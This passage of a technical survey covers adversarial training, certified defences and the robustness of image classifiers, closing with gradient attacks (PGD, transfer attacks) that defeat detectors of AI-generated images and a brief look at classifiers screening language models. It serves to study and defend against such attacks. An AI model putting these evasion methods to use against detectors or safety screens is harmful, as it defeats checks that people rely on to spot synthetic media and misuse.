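The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. Developers approximate the inner maximum with PGD. The algorithm runs as follows:

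1. Take a batch of labelled training images.
2. Add a random change within the budget to each image.
3. Keep the parameters fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each image.
4. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and clip the total change to the budget.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, usually until there have been ten PGD steps.
6. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels, and its gradient with respect to the parameters.
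7. Adjust the parameters slightly to lower that loss.
8. Return to step 1 with a new batch and attack the updated network.

The last step matters because each update changes which inputs fool the network. If the developer made all the adversarial examples in advance, the network could learn to label those correctly but remain vulnerable to new ones.

Generating the attacks takes most of the computing time in adversarial training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that an ordinary training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes through the network. With ten PGD steps and a common choice of loss, an adversarial training step takes about as much as 27 forward passes, or nine times the computation of an ordinary step.

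### What it does to a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact formula. Suppose the score is $w^\top x$ and the label $y$ is +1 or −1, so that $y\,w^\top x$ is the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right. As in FGSM, the attacker shifts every input by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which subtracts $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$ from the margin. With the logistic loss, a standard choice for two classes, adversarial training therefore minimises the average of

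$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big(-y\,w^\top x+\varepsilon\textstyle\sum_i|w_i|\big)\Big)$$

In the earlier example with 3,072 weights of +0.01 or −0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the attack subtracts 0.96 from the margin. An image with a margin of 0.5 has a loss of 0.47 before the attack. The attack lowers its margin to −0.46 and raises its loss to 0.95.

The formula also shows which inputs a robust classifier should ignore. Suppose one input is the faint texture from the cat and dog example, with a value of 0.02 in the direction of the correct class. A weight of $w$ on it adds $0.02w$ to the ordinary margin, but the attacker can take away $0.031w$, so under attack the weight lowers the margin. An input with a value of 0.3 still contributes $0.269w$ after the attack. Ordinary training would use both inputs, while adversarial training pushes the weight on the texture towards zero. If small changes fool networks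 because networks rely on faint predictive patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, adversarial training helps by reducing that reliance.

### Balancing two kinds of error

Training only on altered images gives the developer no direct way to choose between accuracy on ordinary inputs and stability under attack. TRADES, a loss from 2019, separates the two:

$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

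The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second measures how far an attack can move the network's output probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The developer sets $\beta$.

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat an 80% probability of "cat" and 20% of "dog", and the attack changes these to 60% and 40%. The first term is 0.22 and the divergence is 0.09. With $\beta=1$ the total is 0.31, and most of it comes from the network's uncertainty about the unaltered image. With $\beta=5$, the value Bartoldson and colleagues used, the total is 0.68 and two thirds of it comes from the attack, so training does more to keep the output stable.

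### Robust overfitting

The gap that Schmidt and colleagues found between robust accuracy on training and test photographs can widen as training continues. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes this as robust overfitting. Robust accuracy on test images gets worse while the training loss keeps falling and clean accuracy stays stable, so a developer who tracks only those two measures will not notice the decline.

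The simplest remedy is early stopping. The developer holds back some images, attacks them after every epoch (one pass through the training data), and keeps the parameters from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy. Averaging the parameters over many training steps also helps. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reproduces benchmark results in which ResNet-18, a small network, reached 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training and 50.5% with averaged parameters.

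Fitting the training set closely is not always harmful. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analysed a simplified vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. They proved that it can fit attacked training examples almost perfectly and still have a low error rate on new ones, provided that the pattern marking the class is strong compared with the noise and with the budget. Their limit on the robust error rate has the form

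$$\exp\!\Big(-K\big(1-\tau/\|\mu\|\big)^2\Big)$$

where $\tau$ is the budget, $\|\mu\|$ is the strength of the class pattern, and $K$ grows with the number of dimensions and the ratio of signal to noise. If the limit is one in 100 million with almost no attack, it is one in 100 when the budget is half the strength of the pattern. The proof uses artificial data in which one patch carries the class and the rest are noise, so it explains how overfitting can be harmless but does not predict when it will be on photographs.

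### Generated training images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so in 2023 Zekai Wang and colleagues used a diffusion model to generate millions of additional images. The diffusion model was trained only on CIFAR-10, so the method needs no new photographs.

Training with generated images gives large gains in both robust and clean accuracy. In results that Huang and colleagues collected, a WideResNet-34-10 network trained without generated images had 55.3% robust accuracy and 84.6% clean accuracy. The shallower WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.4% and 91.1% with a million generated images, and 67.3% and 92.4% with 20 million.

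It is not obvious why images from a generator trained only on the original photographs should help this much. Image quality partly explains the benefit, since Bartoldson and colleagues got better results from better generators, but Huang and colleagues suspect it may not be the main reason. They cite a finding that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, and their own measurements suggest that networks trained on generated images encode class information in fewer internal dimensions.

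Huang and colleagues also used the diffusion model to guide adversarial training, pushing the classifier's internal values for each attacked image towards those the diffusion model computes for the same image. Without generated images, this raised robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7% and clean accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2%. With 20 million generated images, it added only about half a point to robust accuracy, so the two methods seem to provide much of the same benefit. The second network's training task matters. When they used an encoder trained to classify noisy images rather than generate images, robust accuracy was lower than with no second network.

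### Training with one step

Since the ten attack steps account for most of the computation, many researchers have tried training with a single step, as in FGSM. This often works for many epochs and then fails suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. In one of Pan's runs on CIFAR-10, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch. The training loss did not reveal the problem because the network still resisted the one-step attack it was training on. A slightly stronger test would not have revealed it either, since accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% after such a collapse.

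Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, trace the failure to the fixed size of the step. A single large step tests only one distance from the image, so the network can learn to give the right answer at that distance and a wrong one closer in, where multi-step PGD finds the errors. One collapsed network mostly resisted FGSM with a change of 6/255 but failed at 2/255.

Their method, SORA, changes the step size as training proceeds. It compares the gradient $g$ before the step with the gradient $g'$ after it:

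$$v=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)^\top g'}{\|g\|_1},\qquad \alpha^*=\min\Big(2\varepsilon,\;\frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big)$$

If the loss is linear, the two gradients are equal, $v$ is 1, and SORA uses its largest step, 16 brightness levels at the usual budget. If the loss curves enough to lower $v$ to 0.5, the step shrinks to about 10 levels, and at $v=0$ it is about 5. SORA then picks a random step between zero and $\alpha^*$ for each colour value. Comparing the gradients adds almost no computing time, because training already computes nearly all of $g'$ when it updates the parameters. SORA averages $v$ over recent batches and applies the result to the next one.

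SORA's lead is greatest on images where other one-step methods fail. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, SORA reached 35.5% under AutoAttack with a clean accuracy of 84.9%, while two earlier one-step methods designed to prevent the collapse reached only 1.9%. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, SORA led the better of the two by just 1.4 points. SORA used the same settings for every dataset, and the other methods each used the best single configuration from earlier work, which may not have suited medical images. But a search for better settings, also reported in the SORA paper, found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10.

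Most of SORA's robustness gain seems to come from its adaptive step size. Without it, accuracy under ten-step PGD on PathMNIST fell from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random choice of steps lowered it only to 45.4%. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest step almost throughout, so there was little to adapt to.

Pan compared a network's parameters during the collapse with a running average of their recent values, which stayed robust. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along the straight line from the average to the collapsed parameters, but robust accuracy fell by about three quarters. The training loss therefore does almost nothing to push the parameters back to robust values once they have drifted away.

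His remedy is to test the network with ten-step PGD after each epoch and reset the parameters to their running average if accuracy has dropped more than 8 points below its best. Accuracy never dropped more than 6.5 points in healthy runs, but it dropped at least 9.6 points in the first bad epoch of collapsing ones. The threshold has to be tight, since in one run a limit of 8 points gave a final robust accuracy of 50.6%, while a limit of 10 triggered the reset one epoch too late and gave 7.9%.

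With this safeguard, an improved one-step method averaged 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. This matched multi-step training with averaged parameters and took about half as long as standard multi-step training. None of the four runs collapsed, whereas half of the runs without the safeguard did. Pan notes that four successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 53%.

### Robust accuracy since 2018

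The table shows results over time under AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The first row comes from Pan's benchmark, the 2020 and 2021 leaderboard entries from Talluri, and the 2023 and 2026 entries from Huang and colleagues. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) gives the first ImageNet result. The MeanSparse figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench.

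| Year | Model | Training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 method, later rerun | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | not reported | 44.3% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 and extra real photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 and generated images | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 and 50 million generated images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
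| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 and 300 million generated images | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2024 | The same network with MeanSparse | The same | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| 2026 | ViT-B/2 with diffusion features | CIFAR-10 and 50 million generated images | 95.1% | 72.0% |
| 2022 | Swin-B | ImageNet | 75.1% | 47.4% |
| 2024 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | ImageNet | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| 2026 | ConvNeXt-B with diffusion features | ImageNet and 4 million generated images | 76.3% | 56.4% |

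The leaderboard has no ImageNet models from 2018. Claims of a record are not always reliable. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) claimed an ImageNet record of 38.6%, a month after *A Light Recipe* had reported 47.6% for another network, XCiT-L12.

The highest figures on both datasets come from *MeanSparse* (2024), which adds a step to an existing robust network. The developer computes each internal feature's average over the training set, and the network then replaces any value close to that average with the average itself. This removes small disturbances within that range, but it also makes the function flat there, which can hide gradients from an attack, as rounding does. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, offers some protection against a false result, but an attack designed for MeanSparse would better test the extra 1.6 points on CIFAR-10.

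The 2026 networks are less robust than the 2024 leaders. The 2026 network for CIFAR-10 is more accurate on unaltered images than the 2024 leader, but still less accurate than the best ordinary classifiers, which reach 99.5%. Additional training data explains much of the progress since 2018, because the best network that Huang and colleagues list as trained without generated or extra photographs reached only 57.7%.

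### How far would more computing go?

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether networks fail on CIFAR-10 only because they are too small and have too little data. They did 238 training runs. In the main set, they trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images of seven levels of quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is zero when generated images are statistically indistinguishable from real ones. Their generators' FIDs ranged from 1.65 to 35.54.

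They then fitted a formula for the loss, which in a slightly rearranged form is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{s}}{D^{b}}+E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{r}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the training set grows. Only better images can reduce the third. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the constants on images from four of the generators, and the formula also predicted the loss accurately for two others.

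The formula gives the best network size and number of training images for a fixed amount of computing. With 100 times as much computing, a developer should make the network about 9 times as large and use about 11 times as many images. By this standard, the record holder from 2023 was too large. It had 267 million parameters and reached 70.7%, while the researchers used the same amount of computing to train a network with 79 million parameters that reached 71.6%. With more computing, they trained the WideResNet-94-16 that reached 73.7%.

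The third term sets a limit that no amount of computing can remove. It was 0.56 for one of the best generators and would be 0.48 for perfect images, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%. Getting close to that accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times as much computing as their best network used.

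The 3,000-year forecast extends the curve by a factor of four billion, since the largest run in the main set took about $2.5\times10^{20}$ operations by the researchers' cost formula. A small error in an exponent could change the answer by centuries in either direction. Scaling would be impractical even if the forecast were a thousand times too high, because the same machines would still need three years for a dataset of tiny photographs.

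### What people see in the same images

To find out why accuracy might level off at 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Three team members and GPT-4 classified the altered versions. The people got about 64% right and GPT-4 got 44%. If people would also correctly classify the other 7,371 images, which the network got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, very close to the limit from the formula.

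Some of the altered images no longer matched their labels. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. At 8/255, an attack on a robust network therefore sometimes changes the true class, so the result is not an adversarial example. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and human accuracy rises from 90.5% to 96.5%.

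The human comparison is weaker evidence than the training runs. It used only three researchers, who knew the purpose of the study. The attack targeted the network, so 90.5% does not measure human accuracy under an attack designed to fool people. Which images are invalid also depends on the network attacked, so the close match with the formula's limit may be partly a coincidence. The finding that benchmarks contain mislabelled images does not depend on that match, because the mislabelling is visible in the images. Because of these images, a score of 100% at this budget would not be desirable.

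Later work has neither confirmed nor replaced the forecast. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) repeats the estimate of a plateau near 90%. Improvements since the forecast have come from better methods, as Bartoldson and colleagues recommended. MeanSparse raised their network's robust accuracy by 1.6 points without further adversarial training, closing about a tenth of the gap to the human figure. Huang and colleagues improved robust accuracy with the same number of images and epochs. Such gains reduce the computing needed for a given accuracy, so the 3,000-year estimate applies only to the methods of 2024. Faster processors would also shorten the time, but a machine ten times as fast would still need 300 years.

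### Vision-language encoders

Most of this work concerns classifiers with a fixed list of classes. CLIP, which served as a surrogate in the attacks on chatbots, can sort images into any classes a user describes. It picks the description, such as "a photo of a dog", whose embedding is most similar to the image's. Vision-language models often use CLIP's image encoder, so making the encoder robust could protect many systems at once.

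Training such a model adversarially from scratch takes enormous computing resources, so researchers usually fine-tune an existing one. TeCoA trains the image encoder to keep an attacked picture's embedding close to the text for its correct label. FARE needs no labels and trains the encoder to give an attacked picture the same embedding that the original encoder gave the clean version.

In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated which parts of the network make these models robust. They started with an ordinary CLIP and replaced its layers one by one with those of the FARE version. On Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, replacing only the first layer raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 0% to 55.0%. Also replacing the first attention block raised it to 80.7%, and replacing the remaining layers added little.

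The robust model's first layer acted like a blur filter, weakening the fine detail where much of an adversarial change lies. The first attention block had almost stopped responding to the image. Its output for a random image had an average similarity of 0.95 to its output for a plain white one, compared with 0.37 in ordinary CLIP. The deeper layers had adapted too closely to ImageNet, the fine-tuning dataset. On Flowers102, a dataset of flower photographs, adding more of the robust model's layers gradually lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

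Nie and colleagues therefore left all of CLIP's original parameters unchanged. Their method, R-Adapt, blurs the input slightly and adds a fixed signal to the first block, to imitate what they had seen in the robust models. A developer can derive the signal from a white image without any training, copy it from a robust model, or optimise it on about 2,000 adversarial images, whereas FARE used 1.28 million. Averaged over 16 datasets, R-Adapt improved on FARE by 10.8% in clean accuracy and 4.4% in robust accuracy. It also made larger models such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL more robust.

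If such a simple change can replace most of adversarial fine-tuning, making robust encoders will take much less computation. But several earlier defences that altered pictures before classifying them failed once researchers designed attacks for them, so R-Adapt needs independent tests with attacks designed for it. It also protects only the image encoder. Elias Abad Rocamora and colleagues argued in 2025 that CLIP needs a robust text encoder as well, since an attacker may be able to edit the text that CLIP compares with the image.

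## What does adversarial training cost, and what does it leave unprotected?

Adversarial training takes more computing, lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and protects a classifier mainly against changes like those it trained on. Certified defences prove robustness instead of testing for it, but the proof also covers only one kind of change, and the accuracy it guarantees is lower still.

### Computing time

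Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes eleven forward and backward passes through the network per batch, ten to compute the attack and one to update the parameters, while ordinary training takes one. Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate of nine times the computation is a little lower because the attack steps skip the gradients for the parameters. Large training sets increase the computation further. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Lipschitz Thinking* that training the 2024 record network for CIFAR-10, which used 300 million generated images, took more than $10^{21}$ operations.

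The developer does the extra computation only once, during training. The finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same design, but the loss of accuracy affects every input it receives.

### Accuracy on ordinary inputs

Papers on robust classifiers rarely state how accurate an ordinary classifier would be on the same task. Bunzel looked this up for all 186 models in VanillaBench. One main comparison is with the best ordinary classifier on a public leaderboard, which often has a better design as well as ordinary training. The other is with an ordinary network of the same architecture, which comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training. Bunzel found published figures for exactly the same architecture for 90 models and used a related architecture for another 94. The table gives average losses of clean accuracy in percentage points, and its third column includes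 only exact matches.

| Images and budget | Loss against the best ordinary classifier | Loss against the same architecture | Loss of the ten most robust against the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 7.7 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 29.5 | 14.0 | 21.2 |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of photographs as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The third column probably understates the loss of accuracy, because the ordinary accuracies come from other people's training runs, and for ImageNet Bunzel used the original training recipes instead of later, better ones. One robust network beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.17 points, but that counterpart was a much smaller network used in place of the real one. Compared with the best classifier, the smallest loss at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 was 4.3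 points, for MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

Whether the loss of accuracy is worth accepting depends on how common attacks are. A typical ordinary network in the CIFAR-10 comparison is 96% accurate, so it makes 40,000 errors on a million ordinary images. Losing 7.9 points of accuracy adds 79,000 errors. If the million inputs included only 100 attacks, as in the earlier example of a rare-event detector, adversarial training that stopped all of them would be justified only if each attack did about 790 times as much harm as an ordinary error.

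The loss also varies by class. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 correctly labelled 93% of unaltered cars in CIFAR-10 but only 65% of cats. Under PGD at 8/255, it correctly labelled 67% of the cars and 17% of the cats. Average accuracy therefore hides how little protection some classes get, and an attacker can choose which class to attack.

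### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that some of the loss in accuracy is unavoidable, and proved that this can happen on artificial data. Each example's label is +1 or −1. One input value is also +1 or −1 and matches the label with probability $p$, say 95%. Each of the other values is the label times a small number, plus random noise.

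Suppose there are 2,500 of these faint values, the small number is 0.06, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. One faint value is almost useless for predicting the label, but averaging all 2,500 reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.02, so the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every value by 0.12 moves the average from 0.06 to −0.06, which makes a classifier that relies on it wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first value is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

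No classifier can exceed 95% on both measures here. After the attack, the faint values of a +1 example look exactly like those of an ordinary −1 example, so any classifier that trusts them on ordinary inputs will also trust them under attack. This gives the limit

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\big(1-\text{clean accuracy}\big)$$

With $p$ at 95%, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. More training data would not raise this limit, because the conflict between clean and robust accuracy comes from the data distribution.

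Prach and Lampert doubt that this is true of photographs. They reason that people classify photographs both accurately and robustly, so the difficulty must be in learning such a classifier from the available data. They also ruled out the network's design as the obstacle, because the same architecture reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending only on the training loss. In another test, they removed all but the 16 strongest and 2,560 weakest components of the CIFAR-10 photographs. An ordinary network reached 86% accuracy on test images, but a robust one, which cannot rely on the weak components, reached only 35%.

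Results since 2018 favour their view. Training on generated images raised both clean and robust accuracy, which would be impossible if classifiers were already at a limit like the one in the formula. According to Bunzel, the average clean accuracy of new robust ImageNet models also rose, from 60.3% in 2020 to 77.4% in 2024. A true conflict between clean and robust accuracy may still explain the last few percentage points of loss, since some photographs may be recognisable only by their faint patterns. But it can't explain today's losses alone, because they are too large and too changeable.

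### Changes that training did not cover

Adversarial training does little to encourage robustness to changes larger than the training budget. In the earlier linear classifier with 3,072 small weights, an attack at 8/255 lowers the margin by 0.96, so an image with a margin of 1.5 is still classified correctly. An attack at 16/255 lowers the margin by 1.93, which is enough to misclassify the same image.

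Training against attacks measured by one distance can even leave a classifier more exposed to attacks measured by another. Suppose two linear classifiers both have a margin of 0.4 on some image. The first spreads its weight evenly over 3,072 values, as above, and the second puts a weight of 1 on a single value. An L-infinity attack at 8/255 changes every value slightly, so it defeats the first classifier but only lowers the second's margin to 0.37. An L2 attack of size 0.5 can concentrate its whole change on one value, so it lowers the second classifier's margin to −0.1, but it lowers the first's only to 0.12. L-infinity training penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, so it favours the second kind of classifier.

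Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that robustness to one kind of attack can conflict with robustness to another. Even on MNIST, training against L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks at once (L1 limits the total size of all changes) reached only about 50% accuracy. They attributed part of this to gradient masking, so training with better attacks might help.

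Rotations and patches can far exceed the usual budgets. Turning a photograph by a few degrees can move an edge between black and white by a pixel, which changes a value by 255 brightness steps, or 32 times the L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels covers 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 photograph, but its L2 length can reach 8.7, which is 17 times the usual budget. So adversarial training at 8/255 gives no assurance against either. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested ImageNet classifiers with attacks absent from training, including simulated fog and snow, and concluded that L-infinity tests measure only a narrow part of robustness.

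Malware poses a harder problem. Adversarial training looks for the changes that most increase the model's error within a set the developer defines, but a developer cannot list every change that keeps a program working. If the developer trains on files with a few altered bytes, the attacker can append a block of text, compress the code or rewrite it. For this reason, adversarial training protected Google's file-type model only against small changes.

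For malware, *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead splits each file into blocks, classifies each block separately and takes a majority vote. If the classifier labels 16 of 20 blocks malicious, an attacker who rewrites any 5 blocks can reduce the majority to 11 against 9 but cannot reverse it. This guarantee holds only for changes confined to a few blocks.

### Proofs instead of tests

For a given input, a certified defence computes a radius within which no change can alter the predicted label. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that are labelled correctly and have a large enough radius. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound.

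Exact verification checks a trained network against every allowed change to an input, but the problem is NP-complete for common networks, so the time needed can grow exponentially with their size. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes a faster approximation, interval bound propagation, which passes a range of possible values through each layer. The ranges quickly become too wide because the method doesn't track how values depend on each other. If two neurons both output $x$, and $x$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always 0, but the method computes a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Developers therefore train networks to keep the ranges narrow.

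Lipschitz-bounded networks limit how much the scores can change as the input changes. If the score vector never moves further than the input in L2 distance, then a lead of $M$ for the top class guarantees the label within a radius of $M/\sqrt{2}$. A lead of 0.5, for example, guarantees it within a radius of 0.35. Computing the radius takes one run of the network. Without such a limit, a large lead does not guarantee robustness. On one CIFAR-10 photograph that Brau and colleagues examined, an ordinary network's lead of 10.2 vanished within a distance of about 0.07, while a bounded network had a certified radius of 0.24. For L-infinity changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the undisputed leaders.

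The largest of these networks, from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), have up to 2 billion parameters. Their layers use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, and combine neighbouring pixels by shifting parts of the image sideways. Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no such limit on how fast its output can change. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at comparable radii.

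### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any existing classifier. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the vote cannot change quickly. If the top class has probability $p$, a change of L2 length $r$ can lower it at most to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The class keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half, which gives the certified radius

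$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. With $p=0.8$, the radius is only 0.42. Raising $\sigma$ enlarges the radius for a given $p$, but the classifier must then recognise noisier images, so $p$ usually falls.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so the operator estimates a lower bound from samples. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, the operator can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least 99.93%, which caps the radius at 1.60 for $\sigma=0.5$. With 100,000 copies, the cap is 1.91. The extra samples often help little. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025), using ten times as many samples raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 from 62.6% to 63.0%, while the time per image rose from 6 seconds to 53.

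That method trains one network to represent clean and noisy versions of an image similarly. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) instead uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification, and fine-tunes the classifier on noise chosen to make the denoised image misleading. The table compares their results with those of LipNeXt.

| Method | Images | Clean accuracy | L2 radius | Certified accuracy |
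|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.14 | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.42 | 55.8% |
| Denoised smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 75.2% | 0.5 | 62.8% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 41.0% | 1.0 | 22.4% |
| Contrastive smoothing | ImageNet | 77.4% | 1.0 | 51.2% |
| Denoised smoothing | ImageNet | 79% | 0.5 | 74% |
| Denoised smoothing | ImageNet | 79% | 1.0 | 64% |

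Smoothing is far ahead on ImageNet, probably in part because it can start from a strong existing classifier. However, the denoised-smoothing figures come from 100 test images, so the true value behind the 74% could easily be anywhere from 65% to 82%; the contrastive method used 500 images. On CIFAR-10, provable accuracy is well below accuracy measured under attack. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the best adversarially trained model in VanillaBench keeps 87.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 24 points more than denoised smoothing can certify. Some of that difference may be real robustness that nobody can prove, and some may be errors that AutoAttack failed to find.

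Thousands of runs per image are too many for most services. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the certificate with a test that needs far fewer runs and is calibrated on a sample of ordinary inputs. On ImageNet photographs with a radius of 0.14, the standard method used 50 runs to choose a label and 1,950 to certify it, and it certified 70% of images. The new test used one run instead of the 1,950 and approved 56%.

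The guarantee is weaker, though. On average, at most 5% of all future inputs will have their label changed by an attack and still be approved by the test. If the test approves 56% of inputs, up to 9% of the approved ones could therefore have a changed label. The guarantee holds even if the attacker alters each image in the worst possible way, but the original images must be drawn at random from the usual source, so it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses the originals and can search for ones that fall in the 5%.

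### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate guarantees that a classifier will give the same label to every picture within a set radius of the original, even if that label is wrong. If the classifier confidently mistakes a cat for a dog, it will make the same mistake on all of those pictures. The certificate does not cover rotations, patches or any change larger than the radius.

A certified L2 radius also gives less protection against L-infinity attacks than it may seem to. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph has 150,528 values, and changing each by one brightness step gives an L2 distance of 1.52. A certificate with a radius of 1 therefore does not rule out an attack that changes each value by one step, and the usual L-infinity budget for ImageNet allows four steps.

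Finally, the proof assumes exact mathematics, but the software that applies it can contain errors. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference code for GloRo, a Lipschitz-based method. In one demonstration, the code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that distance succeeded on most of them. A common way of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Methods that approach it from above avoid this error.

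## How do classifiers that police AI systems and AI-made images hold up?

Companies now use classifiers to try to tell AI-generated images from real photographs and to screen language models' prompts and responses. Gradient attacks defeat most image detectors that researchers have tested. The classifiers that screen language models have held up better against paid testers, but most of the evidence comes from the company that built them, and there is no agreed way to measure their robustness.

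### Two ways to recognise a generated image

A trained detector is an ordinary classifier that labels images as real photographs or generated images. Several recent detectors add a simple classifier to CLIP's image encoder instead of training a whole network.

A reconstruction-based detector tests how well a generator can reproduce an image. Many generators first create a compressed version of a picture, which the second half of an autoencoder then turns into pixels. AEROBLADE, a detector from 2024, passes a suspect image through the whole autoencoder and measures how much it changes:

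$$\Delta(x)=d\big(x,\,D(E(x))\big)$$

Here $E$ compresses the image, $D$ restores it, and $d$ measures the visible difference. An image from this generator usually changes less than a photograph does. If the typical difference is 0.01 for generated images and 0.03 for photographs, a threshold of 0.02 separates them. AEROBLADE needs no training, and the developer can cover a new generator by adding its autoencoder. Other detectors of this type, such as DIRE, run the generator's full diffusion process and train a classifier on the differences.

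### Attacks on trained detectors

In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) attacked seven trained detectors with ten steps of PGD, altering both real photographs and images from four generators. The table gives results at a perturbation budget of 16/255. The AUC measures how well a detector's scores separate generated images from real ones.

| What the attacker used | Detectors attacked | AUC before | AUC after |
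|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | the seven | 73% to 99% | 0% to 5% |
| The other six detectors | the seven | 73% to 99% | 2% to 36% |
| All seven detectors | five others, built independently | 70% to 93% | 15% to 67% |

An AUC near 0% means the detector almost always rated the real photographs as more suspicious than the AI-made images. Random noise of similar size reduced the detector's performance far less.

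The second row probably overstates how well the attack transfers to an unfamiliar detector, because the other six detectors usually included one closely related to the target. Attacks computed on a single CLIP-based detector worked well on other CLIP-based detectors, but two detectors of a different design kept AUCs of at least 93%. The five independent detectors are a fairer test. Three kept AUCs of 56% to 67%, and the other two fell to 15% and 34%.

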